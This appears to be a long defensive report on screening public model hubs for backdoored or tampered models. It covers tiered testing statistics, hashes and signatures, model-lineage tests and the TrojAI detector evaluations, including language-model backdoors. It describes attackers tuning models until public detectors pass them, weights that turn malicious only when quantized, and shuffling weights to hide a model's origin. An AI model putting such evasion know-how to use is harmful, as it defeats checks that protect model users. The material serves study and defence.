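Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that the scores of clean and bad models follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for clean models and 3 for bad ones. This would be a good test, with an AUC of 0.98. The best threshold is then as follows.

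| Prevalence | Likelihood ratio needed | Score threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 99% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3.04 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% |

Every row uses the same test. When 1 model in 10 is bad, a model is worth flagging even if its score is more typical of clean models. When 1 in 100,000 is bad, the threshold that minimizes cost misses four fifths of the bad models, because a lower threshold would raise too many false alarms.

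A series gets around this in two ways. First, each tier raises the prevalence for the next. In the pool of 1,000 models, 1% are bad, but among those the first tier flags, 8.3% are. The second tier therefore needs a likelihood ratio only a ninth as high as a single test would need to reach the same final prevalence.

Second, a false alarm takes less effort to resolve at an early tier. An alarm at the last tier might take an analyst a day, while an alarm at the first tier only starts another automatic test, which might take a hundredth of the effort. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, this difference lowers the first tier's required likelihood ratio from 100 to just 1 and its threshold from 3.04 to 1.50. The tier then catches 93% of bad models instead of 49%, assuming that the next test will recognize every bad model it receives. Early thresholds should be low because a miss is just as final at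 the first tier as at the last, since a cleared model gets no further tests.

Blood banks and doctors used the same HIV tests with different thresholds. According to CDC, blood banks rejected any donation that was positive on the immunoassay, whatever later tests found. Doctors also needed a confirming test before telling the donor that they were infected. The thresholds differed because throwing away a unit of clean blood does little harm, but a false diagnosis in the 1980s could end a marriage or lead to someone losing their job. Meyer and Pauker wanted public officials to state these trade-offs openly, including how many engagements should end to prevent one infection.

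### When tests make the same mistakes

Multiplying two tests' error rates can give a badly wrong combined error rate if both tests give wrong results on the same cases. For example, among a million clean models, 5,000 might be unusual in some harmless way that triggers both tests. Each test might also flag 0.5% of the other 995,000 at random.

Each test then flags 9,975 clean models, so its false positive rate, measured alone, is about 1%. Both tests flag the 5,000 unusual models and about 25 other clean ones, which is 50 times the roughly 100 that multiplying their false positive rates would suggest. If the pool also holds 100 bad models and the tests catch them all, the predictive value is 2% instead of the expected 50%. A third test with the same weakness would clear only the 25 others and still flag the 5,000 unusual models.

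HIV laboratories faced this problem. All the licensed tests of 1988 used virus grown in human cells, and some people have antibodies that react to leftover material from those cells. Meyer and Pauker mention two false positive blots from this cause. Repeating the immunoassay helps if the laboratory made an error, but not if the person's blood really does react. Repeating a test that reads a model's weights is even less useful, because the same file normally gets the same score.

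A second test helps more if it is built differently from the first. *A second discriminator for biological false positive results in enzyme-linked immunosorbent assays* (1987) compared two immunoassays whose makers had grown the virus in different cell lines. Each gave false positives in about 0.5% of blood donors, but in distinct groups of donors. *A Human Immunodeficiency Virus Screening Algorithm to Address the High Rate* reports a similar success in Japan, where one immunoassay flagged 27 of 6,461 pregnant women and a different one then flagged only one of the 27. Further tests confirmed that she was infected and that the other 26 were not. Because the sample included only 26 false positives, the second test could still wrongly flag up to 11% of such cases in the long run.

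Two tests can also miss the same cases. The immunoassay and the blot both look for antibodies, which take time to appear, so both can miss someone who has only recently caught HIV. Flagging everyone who tests positive on either one would not find these people. In a series, however, shared misses lower sensitivity less than independent ones do. If two tests with a sensitivity of 90% miss exactly the same bad models, the pair catches 90% of bad models, compared with 81% if the misses are independent.

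Experiments that run several backdoor detectors on the same models, such as the blind tests of the US TrojAI programme, can measure how often the detectors share errors.

### Attackers who adapt

Neither HIV nor a face changes to evade a test. The closest thing to evasion in the military's programme, as CDC points out, is that people who suspected they were infected may have stopped applying. That would have lowered the prevalence of HIV among applicants without changing the tests' accuracy.

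Someone who plants a backdoor can download a public detector, run it on the model, and keep adjusting the model until it passes. The detector's sensitivity as measured on older backdoors then no longer applies. Its false positive rate is more dependable, because publishers of clean models have little reason to change them in response to the test.

An attacker who adapts does the most damage to tests placed in series. In a ten-stage cascade, the attacker needs to get past only one stage, because any stage can clear them. The first stage is the easiest to practise against because it takes the least computation to run. Adding stages in series gives no protection against such an attacker, and each added stage gives them another chance to be cleared.

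A screener can reduce the damage by sending a random sample of cleared models on to the next tier. Suppose an attacker has uploaded 100 models that always pass the first tier, and the screener forwards 1 in 50 of the models that pass. The chance that at least one of the 100 reaches the second tier is 87%. On a hub with three million models, this would take about 60,000 extra tests. The sample would also give the screener some evidence about how many tampered models the first tier misses. Burke and colleagues could not get this kind of evidence from retesting positives alone.

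## Checking that a model is what it claims to be

In September 2026 someone began uploading fake versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to Hugging Face. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, as Antipov reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026). The most popular, qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. It contained a script that made the user's server mine cryptocurrency, and no model. Hugging Face's scanners missed it. The company removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

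Checking whether the repository contained any weights would have exposed qwen2-tiny. Checking file sizes also helps. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a separate fake from March that had a 10.2-kilobyte file in place of weights. At two bytes per weight, a file that size can hold about 5,000 weights, while the smallest real Qwen2 has roughly half a billion. A repository that does contain a model takes more work to check.

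### Hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash.

Hashes help find copies of a file that someone has already identified. After Malspark's scan, Hugging Face disabled the five malicious GGUF repositories, but one of the files was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), published by the German site KIberblick, describes how the site's staff recognized the file on 29 November without downloading it. They requested only the manifest, a short list of the model's files and their hashes, which contained the hash of a file from Malspark's analysis. The model's page showed 173 downloads.

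The chance that two different files share a SHA-256 hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A screener could compare all of the roughly 5 trillion pairs of repositories on Hugging Face and expect no false matches.

But hashing can identify only exact copies. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the file's hash, although a screener can avoid this problem by hashing each table of weights separately. Fine-tuning and quantization change the weights themselves, so a correctly labeled model can still match no known hash.

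### Signatures

A user checking a download against its official hash needs a reliable source for that hash, because an attacker who can replace a model on a website may also be able to replace the hash posted beside it. A digital signature solves this problem because signing the hashes requires a key that only the publisher holds.

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), built by engineers at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

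1. The publisher's computer hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key and releases the signature with the model.
3. The user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. If anyone has altered a file since the signing, the check fails.

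According to OpenSSF, publishers can sign models with their own keys, a certificate, or the Sigstore service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an existing account, such as an email account, and gets a short-lived key tied to it, so there is no permanent key to lose. The user has to know which account should have signed the model, because the checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the expected identity and the company that vouches for it. Whoever ran Mir2k, the account behind two of the malicious GGUF models, could have signed those files, and the signature would have been valid for Mir2k.

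A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since the key holder signed them, but it gives no evidence that the model was harmless then. If a publisher adds a backdoor before signing, the signature will still be valid. Google (2025) recommends signing partly because nobody can inspect a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, but for the same reason, the signer may not know what the weights contain.

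Few publishers sign anything, though NVIDIA signs models in its own catalogue. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits (signed records of a change) in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. That count predates OpenSSF's tool. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.9 billion commits in ordinary software, but only 0.02% of the signed ones used the certificate family that includes Sigstore's. As long as most honest publishers don't sign, a missing signature is no reason to suspect a model.

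### Quantized copies

Even when a developer signs a model, many people run a quantized copy that someone else made. The copy's maker can sign it too, but that signature doesn't show that the copy came from the developer's weights. The direct way to check is to repeat the quantization on those weights and compare the result's hash with the copy's.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could do this from the published information. None recorded everything needed. The missing item in every case was the build environment, including the compiler and its settings, which affects how the computer rounds intermediate results.

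Using only the published descriptions, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of four repositories' files in a popular 4-bit format. After working out one missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each table of weights, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors.

Without an exact match, a screener has to decide whether the differences are harmless rounding. In one set of experiments, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights was indistinguishable from rounding differences between computers, and a statistical test missed a targeted change to the table that represents words. Exact reproduction can also miss an attack. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that become malicious only when quantized, so repeating an honest quantization reproduces the malicious copy exactly.

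### Testing whether two models are related

If a model's hashes match nothing and its publisher names no base model, a lineage test can still find one, because a fine-tune normally keeps much of the structure of the weights it started from.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of the null hypothesis that two models' weights are independent. The hypothesis is true if the models' training began from separate random weights, even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's answers. It is false if one model is a fine-tune of the other, if both come from the same base, or if someone copied some layers from one into the other.

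The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if the models are independent. Calculating it requires knowing how similar independent models tend to be, but training thousands of models to find out would be far too expensive. Zhu and colleagues avoid that training by using a symmetry in the networks.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and swapping two of them, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, does not change the model's output. The random starting weights make every order of the units equally likely, and standard training methods treat all units alike. So if a model was trained independently of another, its training was just as likely to produce the same model with its units in any other order.

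For models A and B, the test works as follows:

1. Measure the similarity between the weights of A and B.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random T times, and measure the similarity between each shuffled copy and B.
3. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar to B as A is) ÷ (T + 1)

If A and B are independent, A has the same chance of landing at any rank among the T + 1 versions. A p-value of 0.01 or less then occurs at most 1% of the time, so statisticians call it exact. This holds no matter how the developer trained B. If B is a fine-tune of A, each unit in B still resembles the unit in the same position in A. Shuffling destroys this alignment, so A matches B more closely than any of the shuffled copies do.

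With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in A with a similar one in B and checks whether the paired units sit in the same positions. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, and its behaviour follows from a standard formula. The screener therefore needs no copies and can obtain much smaller p-values. The researchers calculate a p-value for each of the L layers and combine them with Fisher's method. If the models are independent, −2 times the sum of the p-values' logarithms follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

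### Results on known families

The team tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. The faster test gave all 69 pairs of related models p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number the software could represent. The p-values for the other 141 pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated models. The related models included Llemma, which was further trained on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its base, Llama 2.

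Similar training did not cause false matches. The researchers trained two models on the same data from different random weights and compared them at four points in training. The p-values from the faster test ranged from 0.12 to 0.82.

They also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Its weights matched those of Meta's Llama 2 70B, again with a p-value too small to represent. Palmyra-Fin, a model of the same size and design from another developer, had a p-value of 0.54. The match confirms that Miqu and Llama 2 are related, but the test cannot show which was derived from the other, or whether both were fine-tuned from the same base model. Settling a dispute over who copied whom requires other evidence, such as release dates.

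### Disguised weights and reused parts

The symmetry that makes the p-value exact also makes it easy to hide a model's origin. Someone can fine-tune a model, shuffle its hidden units without changing its answers, and publish the result. When Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2 by shuffling, rotating and rescaling its weights, the faster test gave a p-value of 0.52 between the disguised copy and the original, as if they were unrelated.

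Their second test works despite this disguise. In Llama and many similar models, two tables of weights feed the same hidden units, and the layer multiplies their results unit by unit. Anyone who shuffles one table must shuffle the other the same way to preserve the model's answers. The test pairs up the units of two models using one table, pairs them up again using the other, and checks whether the pairings agree. In related models they agree even after a shuffle. The disguised copy of Llama 2 again scored below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

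This robust test has no exact guarantee, because the researchers cannot list every possible disguise, but its scores behaved like p-values on the 141 independent pairs. In a harder trial, they took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced one layer's feed-forward part, which contains these hidden units, with a new one trained from scratch to imitate it. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn. The highest score for any replaced layer was about 10⁻²⁶.

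The tests can also find reused parts, which a screener who looked only at whole models could miss. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines some layers from another model, Mistral-7B, with new ones of a different design. In its first block, one attention table matched Mistral's with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁸⁹, while two of the feed-forward tables had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, which are no evidence of reuse. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and concluded that Meta had probably dropped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29.

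### Testing with outputs alone

Some companies let customers query a model but keep its weights private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a way to test whether such a model was derived from another. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. The prompts avoid phrases such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete in the same way.

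Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester also measures how often the suspect model agrees with a set of control models. The suspect counts as derived only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control.

The researchers tried this on two collections of Hugging Face models, more than 600 in total. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct (its predictive value). Derived models made up 383 of the 531 models in the larger collection, and the predictive value would be lower in a pool where their share was smaller.

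Using more prompts identified more of the derived models but made the matches less reliable. In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised sensitivity from 56% to 77% and lowered the predictive value from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts let the test detect smaller similarities, and some of these come from shared training data. For example, two medical models can give similar answers even if neither developer used the other's weights.

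Good controls prevent some of these errors. With only four randomly chosen controls, the predictive value fell below 10% in the larger collection, which included specialized models for coding and medicine. Nikolić and colleagues did not address publishers who deliberately change a model's answers to hide its origin. The tests by Zhu and colleagues are better when the weights are available.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with models that may have several relatives. Its method repeatedly checks whether any remaining candidate is significantly more similar to the suspect model than expected, and moves any that are to a short list, stopping when no more qualify. The list contains all the true relatives with a chosen level of confidence. The method suits a screener who has the resources to compare a suspect with a few possible bases but not with hundreds.

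Developers can also plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that later identifies their model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning, quantization, merging and pruning can make current watermarks for tracing a model's output undetectable. All four are common ways of adapting an open model.

### False matches in 100,000 comparisons

Meta trained Llama 2 and the original Llama independently, but the pair scored 0.049 in the robust test, which would count as a match at the common threshold of 0.05. About 7 of 141 independent pairs should score that low by chance, so this result does not indicate a flaw in the test.

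False matches increase with the number of comparisons. A screener who compares 1,000 suspects with 100 possible base models makes 100,000 comparisons. If none of the models are related and the threshold is 0.01, about 1,000 of those comparisons will be false matches. If the comparisons are independent, a suspect with no relatives has a 63% chance of matching at least one of the 100 bases.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false match below 5%, the screener uses this threshold:

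0.05 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0000005

The correction works even if the comparisons are not independent. A related method, Holm–Bonferroni, gives the same guarantee but loosens the threshold after each p-value that passes. The smallest of m p-values must be at most 0.05/m, the next smallest at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and testing stops at the first failure. Nikolić and colleagues use this method when they compare a possible parent with all the controls.

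The Benjamini–Hochberg correction accepts some false matches but limits their share. The screener sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k ÷ 100,000) × 0.05

and accepts the k smallest as matches. If the comparisons are independent, at most 5% of the accepted matches will be false on average.

The table shows what to expect if the test gives every truly related pair an extremely small p-value.

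| Method | Threshold with 500 related pairs | False matches | Threshold with 5 related pairs | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.01 | 995 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 0.00026 | 26 | about 0.000003 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni | 0.0000005 | 0.05 | 0.0000005 | 0.05 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold becomes stricter when related pairs are rare, and the screener does not need to know in advance how rare they are. Bonferroni is stricter still, and with a weaker test it would miss more true relationships.

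For the faster weight test, the choice of threshold hardly matters, because related pairs had p-values hundreds of orders of magnitude below even the Bonferroni threshold. The version with shuffled copies would need about two million copies per comparison to reach that threshold, so it could never detect a match with 99.

These corrections account only for chance matches. Two medical models that agree because of similar training data will agree on new prompts too, and with enough prompts their p-value can pass any threshold, however strict. Better controls can solve this problem.

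### What the screener does with a match

If a model's hashes match those of an official release, nobody has tampered with it since the release. It may still contain a backdoor from the original developer, but the screener needs to test that release only once because the result applies to every exact copy.

A lineage match is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing, because most fine-tunes are presumably legitimate. The match confirms the base model the publisher named, or identifies it if the publisher left the field blank, which is common. Either way, the screener learns which base to use for calculating the weight difference. If several related models match, the one with the smallest difference is a sensible first choice.

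A match that contradicts the publisher's claim needs an explanation, whether or not the model contains a backdoor. The screener should ask the publisher for one and send the model on for closer tests.

Models that match nothing also go on to further screening, but with no base model for comparison, the screener has to rely on tests that need only the suspect model. Some of these models really are new. Others may have a base that is missing from the screener's collection, or may be disguised in a way that the test cannot detect.

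## The TrojAI programme's blind tests of backdoor detectors

A screener who cannot identify a model's base can test only the model itself. In 2019, the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), a research programme on this problem. Teams wrote software to decide whether a finished model had a backdoor, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran it on models the teams had never seen. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International as the lead research organizations. Work began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

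*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a model that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The model still recognizes ordinary stop signs, but anyone can make it misread one by putting a yellow sticker on the sign.

### How the tests worked

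For each round, NIST and its partners trained a collection of models, planted backdoors in about half of them, and split the collection into a training group, a test group and, in most rounds, a holdout group. The teams received the training models to develop their detectors. NIST kept the test models, ran each submitted detector on them, and reported the score. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could have tuned a detector to the test models by trial and error. To check for this, NIST tested the better detectors again on the holdout models.

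NIST ran the detectors itself, without network access, instead of sending the hidden models to the teams. The programme's goal was automatic detection, and people who had the models might have looked for the backdoors by hand.

The organizers built 19,264 models in 27 sets. The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020 and moved on to text models, object detectors, malware classifiers, game-playing agents and finally language models with up to 9 billion weights. The organizers cut the training groups from 1,000 models in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round, because a real screener may have few examples.

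The organizers released only models that were accurate at their task, because a badly trained model that confuses two kinds of sign can look as if it has a backdoor. False alarms were still a major problem. A public hub has no accuracy requirement, so the same detectors would probably raise more false alarms there.

### Scores and targets

Each detector gave the probability that a model had a backdoor. The main measure at first was cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Calling a clean model 90% likely to be backdoored scores 2.3 for that model, and calling it 99.9% likely scores 6.9. Each round had a score that a detector had to reach to beat it. A detector also had to score below 0.44 on the test models to qualify for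 the holdout models. Giving the correct answer a probability of about 64% every time would score 0.44.

Teams soon learned to improve their cross-entropy without getting better at telling clean models from backdoored ones. In a round on PDF malware classifiers, one team submitted a detector that output only 0 or 0.92 and had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. Another of the team's detectors had the best AUC, 0.992, but a worse cross-entropy, 0.244. The programme later made AUC its main measure. A screener would also prefer the detector with the higher AUC, because it ranks models better and lets the screener choose among many thresholds.

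### Reading the weights

In most of the weight-analysis methods, a team takes models it knows to be clean or backdoored, turns each into a list of numbers, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. These methods differ mainly in which numbers they use.

ICSI computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight. It also measured the structure of each table of weights, for example with the stable rank:

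stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) ÷ σ₁²

The σ's are the table's singular values, which measure how strongly it amplifies its input in different directions, and σ₁ is the largest. Four equal values give a stable rank of 4, while values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.03 because one direction dominates. A backdoor that added one very strong direction would lower the stable rank.

SRI wanted a classifier that could learn its own statistics from the raw weights but give the same answer for any order of the hidden units. SRI worked out what such a function must look like by writing it as a Taylor series, a sum of a constant, multiples of the inputs, multiples of their products, and so on. For three inputs, the series has 13 coefficients up to the second order. If reordering the inputs must not change the result, many of these have to be equal, and only four free ones remain:

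f = a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)²

The number is still four with 1,000 inputs, instead of about a million. The formula needs only sums over the inputs, so SRI built a network that alternates learned layers with sums over the rows and columns of a weight table. In the PDF malware round, it had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version given only histograms of the weights. But it needed too much memory for larger models. Even ten tables of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes.

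Another method uses the weights themselves. It subtracts the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect, scales the differences, and applies logistic regression:

probability of a backdoor = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of differences, and w and b are learned in training. A model has far more weights than a team has training models, so the method keeps only the 25 most informative tables and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. Subtracting the reference raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round.

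The subtraction makes sense only if a weight in a given position has the same function in both models, as it usually does in fine-tunes of the same base. For models trained from different random weights, the researchers sorted the weights in each table by value, which makes their original order irrelevant. On one set of digit-reading models from outside the programme, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But on a set of TrojAI image models where position carried information, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. A screener who knows the base model should therefore keep the weights in their original order.

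The simplest test came from the University of California San Diego and uses only a classifier's last layer. A backdoor that sends every kind of input to one class tends to give that class unusually large positive weights. The test adds up the weights for each class and checks for an outlier with Dixon's Q. This is the gap between the highest sum and the next one, divided by the full range, so sums of 3, 4, 5 and 13 give a Q of 0.8. The test needs known models only to choose the threshold.

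### Searching for the trigger

To run trigger inversion on an image classifier, a scanner adds the same small patch to a set of clean images and calculates how to change each pixel of the patch to make a chosen wrong answer more likely. After many small changes, the patch may make the model give that wrong answer for nearly all the images. If a very small patch can do this, the model probably has a backdoor.

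The attacker's chosen class is unknown, so the scanner may have to try every class. If the backdoor affects only images from one class, the scanner has to try pairs of classes, and a model with 100 classes has 9,900 pairs. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, starts by trying many classes but spends most of its time on those where the patch is shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

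Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed slightly. Purdue's DBS method represents the unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights. A temperature setting controls how far the mixture concentrates on one token. At a low temperature, the result is close to a real word, but the search easily gets stuck on a wrong one. DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

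These searches can take a very long time on object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. NIST allowed ten minutes per model in one round, but several existing scanners took 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN needed only a few hundred seconds because it dropped unlikely combinations of objects and classes early.

### Results by round

In all nine rounds from June 2020 to January 2022, the best trigger-inversion detector had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.95. The table compares the best AUCs the teams reported for the two approaches in the January 2022 round and later rounds.

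| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Three text tasks | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
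| February 2024 | Network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 | none reported |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. The table only partly supports this, because weight analysis did as well or better in about half of these rounds. The report also counts the SRI method for game-playing agents as trigger inversion, but that method measured how small changes in what an agent observed affected its actions and its estimates of future reward, without looking for a trigger.

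The evidence that weight analysis gets worse on large models is also mixed. ICSI found lower accuracy on larger models when the training data and the trigger stayed the same. But it warned that larger models produce more numbers to analyse, so the classifier needs more training examples. The first language-model round supplied only 12 training examples.

Classifiers trained on weights also seem to do worse when the models are more varied. Between the two object-detection rounds, the logistic regression method's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.52, about as good as guessing. According to Purdue's researchers, the earlier round favoured such classifiers because it used only two model designs and one dataset, while the later round used several designs and datasets. A screener with many labelled fine-tunes of one large base model might therefore do better than the programme's results suggest.

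Weight analysis was usually much faster. ICSI's method took between 9 and 50 minutes to process all the models in six of the seven rounds ICSI reported. The seventh, an object-detection round where the method calculated many more statistics, took 34 hours.

Trigger inversion also produces a suspected trigger that the screener can try, rather than only a probability, as a weight score does. Researchers at Indiana University, who worked on both approaches, suggested screening models by their weights first and then confirming the alarms with trigger inversion, but left this for future work.

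### The language-model rounds

For the first language-model round, the organizers fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model. Each backdoored model responded to one random sentence with another, both between 5 and 20 words long. Purdue and SRI each reached an AUC of 1.00.

Purdue's method, BAIT, looks for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model a set of ordinary prompts.
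2. Add the same first token of a possible response to each.
3. Check whether the model continues in the same way, with high probability, whatever the prompt was.
4. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary.

Backdoor training teaches the model to link each token of the hidden response so strongly to the next that the first token can elicit the rest, even without the trigger. After most other first tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. BAIT flags the model if it finds a response whose average likelihood is above a threshold.

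SRI's method looks for memorized text in a similar way. It compares the probability the model assigns to the end of a sentence, given its beginning, with the probability it assigns to the same ending in general. A very large difference suggests that the model has memorized the sentence.

The test group had only 12 models. If six were clean and six backdoored, random guessing would rank them perfectly once in 924 attempts, so BAIT's perfect score is unlikely to be luck. BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at the first attempt, without adjustment. But raising no false alarms on six clean models is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 39%. In a larger experiment on 125 language models, Purdue reported an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT and 0.61 for five search methods it adapted for comparison.

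Both methods depend on the hidden response being fixed text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no single sentence to find. Reese and colleagues still regard backdoors in language models as an unsolved problem, because there are an enormous number of possible inputs and a trigger can be a topic or the context of a conversation.

### Detectors that work only on familiar models

NIST checked whether the detectors had learned general signs of a backdoor or just quirks of their training models. In the February 2021 image round, three early submissions from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the training models but badly on the hidden ones. The team's next detector did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. NIST found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test models, since scores on the test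 and holdout models were similar.

A detector that did well on hidden models from its own round could still do poorly on models from other rounds. NIST ran detectors from three image rounds on models from all three, which all classified artificial traffic signs. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Another team's did well on the February 2021 round but poorly on the two earlier ones. The Purdue and Rutgers team's detectors generalized better with each round, which suggests that experience with more kinds of models helped.

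A detector's settings can also change its result. NIST took a detector with an AUC of 0.95 in the PDF malware round and tried hundreds of values for one setting. Scores tended to change most for the models that the detector misclassified or classified with little confidence. A screener could therefore run a fast detector several times with slightly different settings and send models with unstable scores to the next tier.

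### Combining detectors

The programme collected many detectors' scores for the same models, so the test team could measure how much combining detectors helped. In one study, the researchers used two statistical methods to combine the better detectors in each of the first nine rounds. On the test models, a combination beat every individual detector in all nine rounds. However, the researchers had fitted the combinations to those test scores, so the holdout models give a fairer comparison. On the holdout models, a combination was best in five rounds and an individual detector in four.

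A second study used random forests in two rounds. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows cross-entropy on the holdout models.

| | December 2020, images | April 2021, text |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| Best forest using one team's detectors | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Small forest using several teams' detectors | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Forest using all eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |

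In the first round, the small forest used five of the 17 eligible detectors and reduced cross-entropy by about half. In the second, it used four of seven and reduced cross-entropy by about a quarter. Most of the benefit came from mixing different teams' methods, and adding more detectors after that helped little. Some of the improvement may come from better-calibrated probabilities rather than better separation of clean and backdoored models. The forests also had every detector's score for nearly every model, whereas a pipeline that runs its slower tests only on flagged models would not.

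The researchers suspected that some combinations failed because the detectors made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two detectors' scores was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round and the group of models. But these figures overstate the overlap in mistakes, because two good detectors will agree on most models by both being right. If half the models are backdoored, and two detectors are each right 90% of the time on both clean and backdoored models and make independent errors, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.64.

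The clean models that many detectors got wrong are better evidence of shared errors. Of the 252 clean test models in the March 2021 text round, 36 were each wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Half of those 36 had been trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of the round's 11 datasets. Independent errors would have been spread more evenly across the datasets. If a hub had many clean models like these, a second detector could repeat the first one's false alarms.

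### Backdoors that nobody planted

A clean model can also have a trigger. A model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow if most pictures of cows in its training data show grass. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans", and attackers could exploit them as they would a planted backdoor.

Trigger inversion may raise false alarms on natural backdoors, because the search can find a real trigger that nobody planted. Suppose 1% of clean models have a natural trigger that the test cannot distinguish from a planted one, and the test finds 90% of these triggers. The false positive rate is then at least 0.9%, or 9,000 false alarms per million clean models.

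The screener can remove this limit by counting any model with a reliable trigger as bad, whether or not someone planted the trigger. The 9,000 alarms then become correct, and the predictive value rises. This makes sense if the aim is to protect users, who are at risk either way, but it doesn't help the screener find malicious publishers.

Purdue's Ex-Ray can recognize some natural triggers. It identifies the hidden units that distinguish two classes in ordinary images and compares them with the units that the suspected trigger affects. If the two sets largely match, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. Adding this check to an existing scanner improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%.

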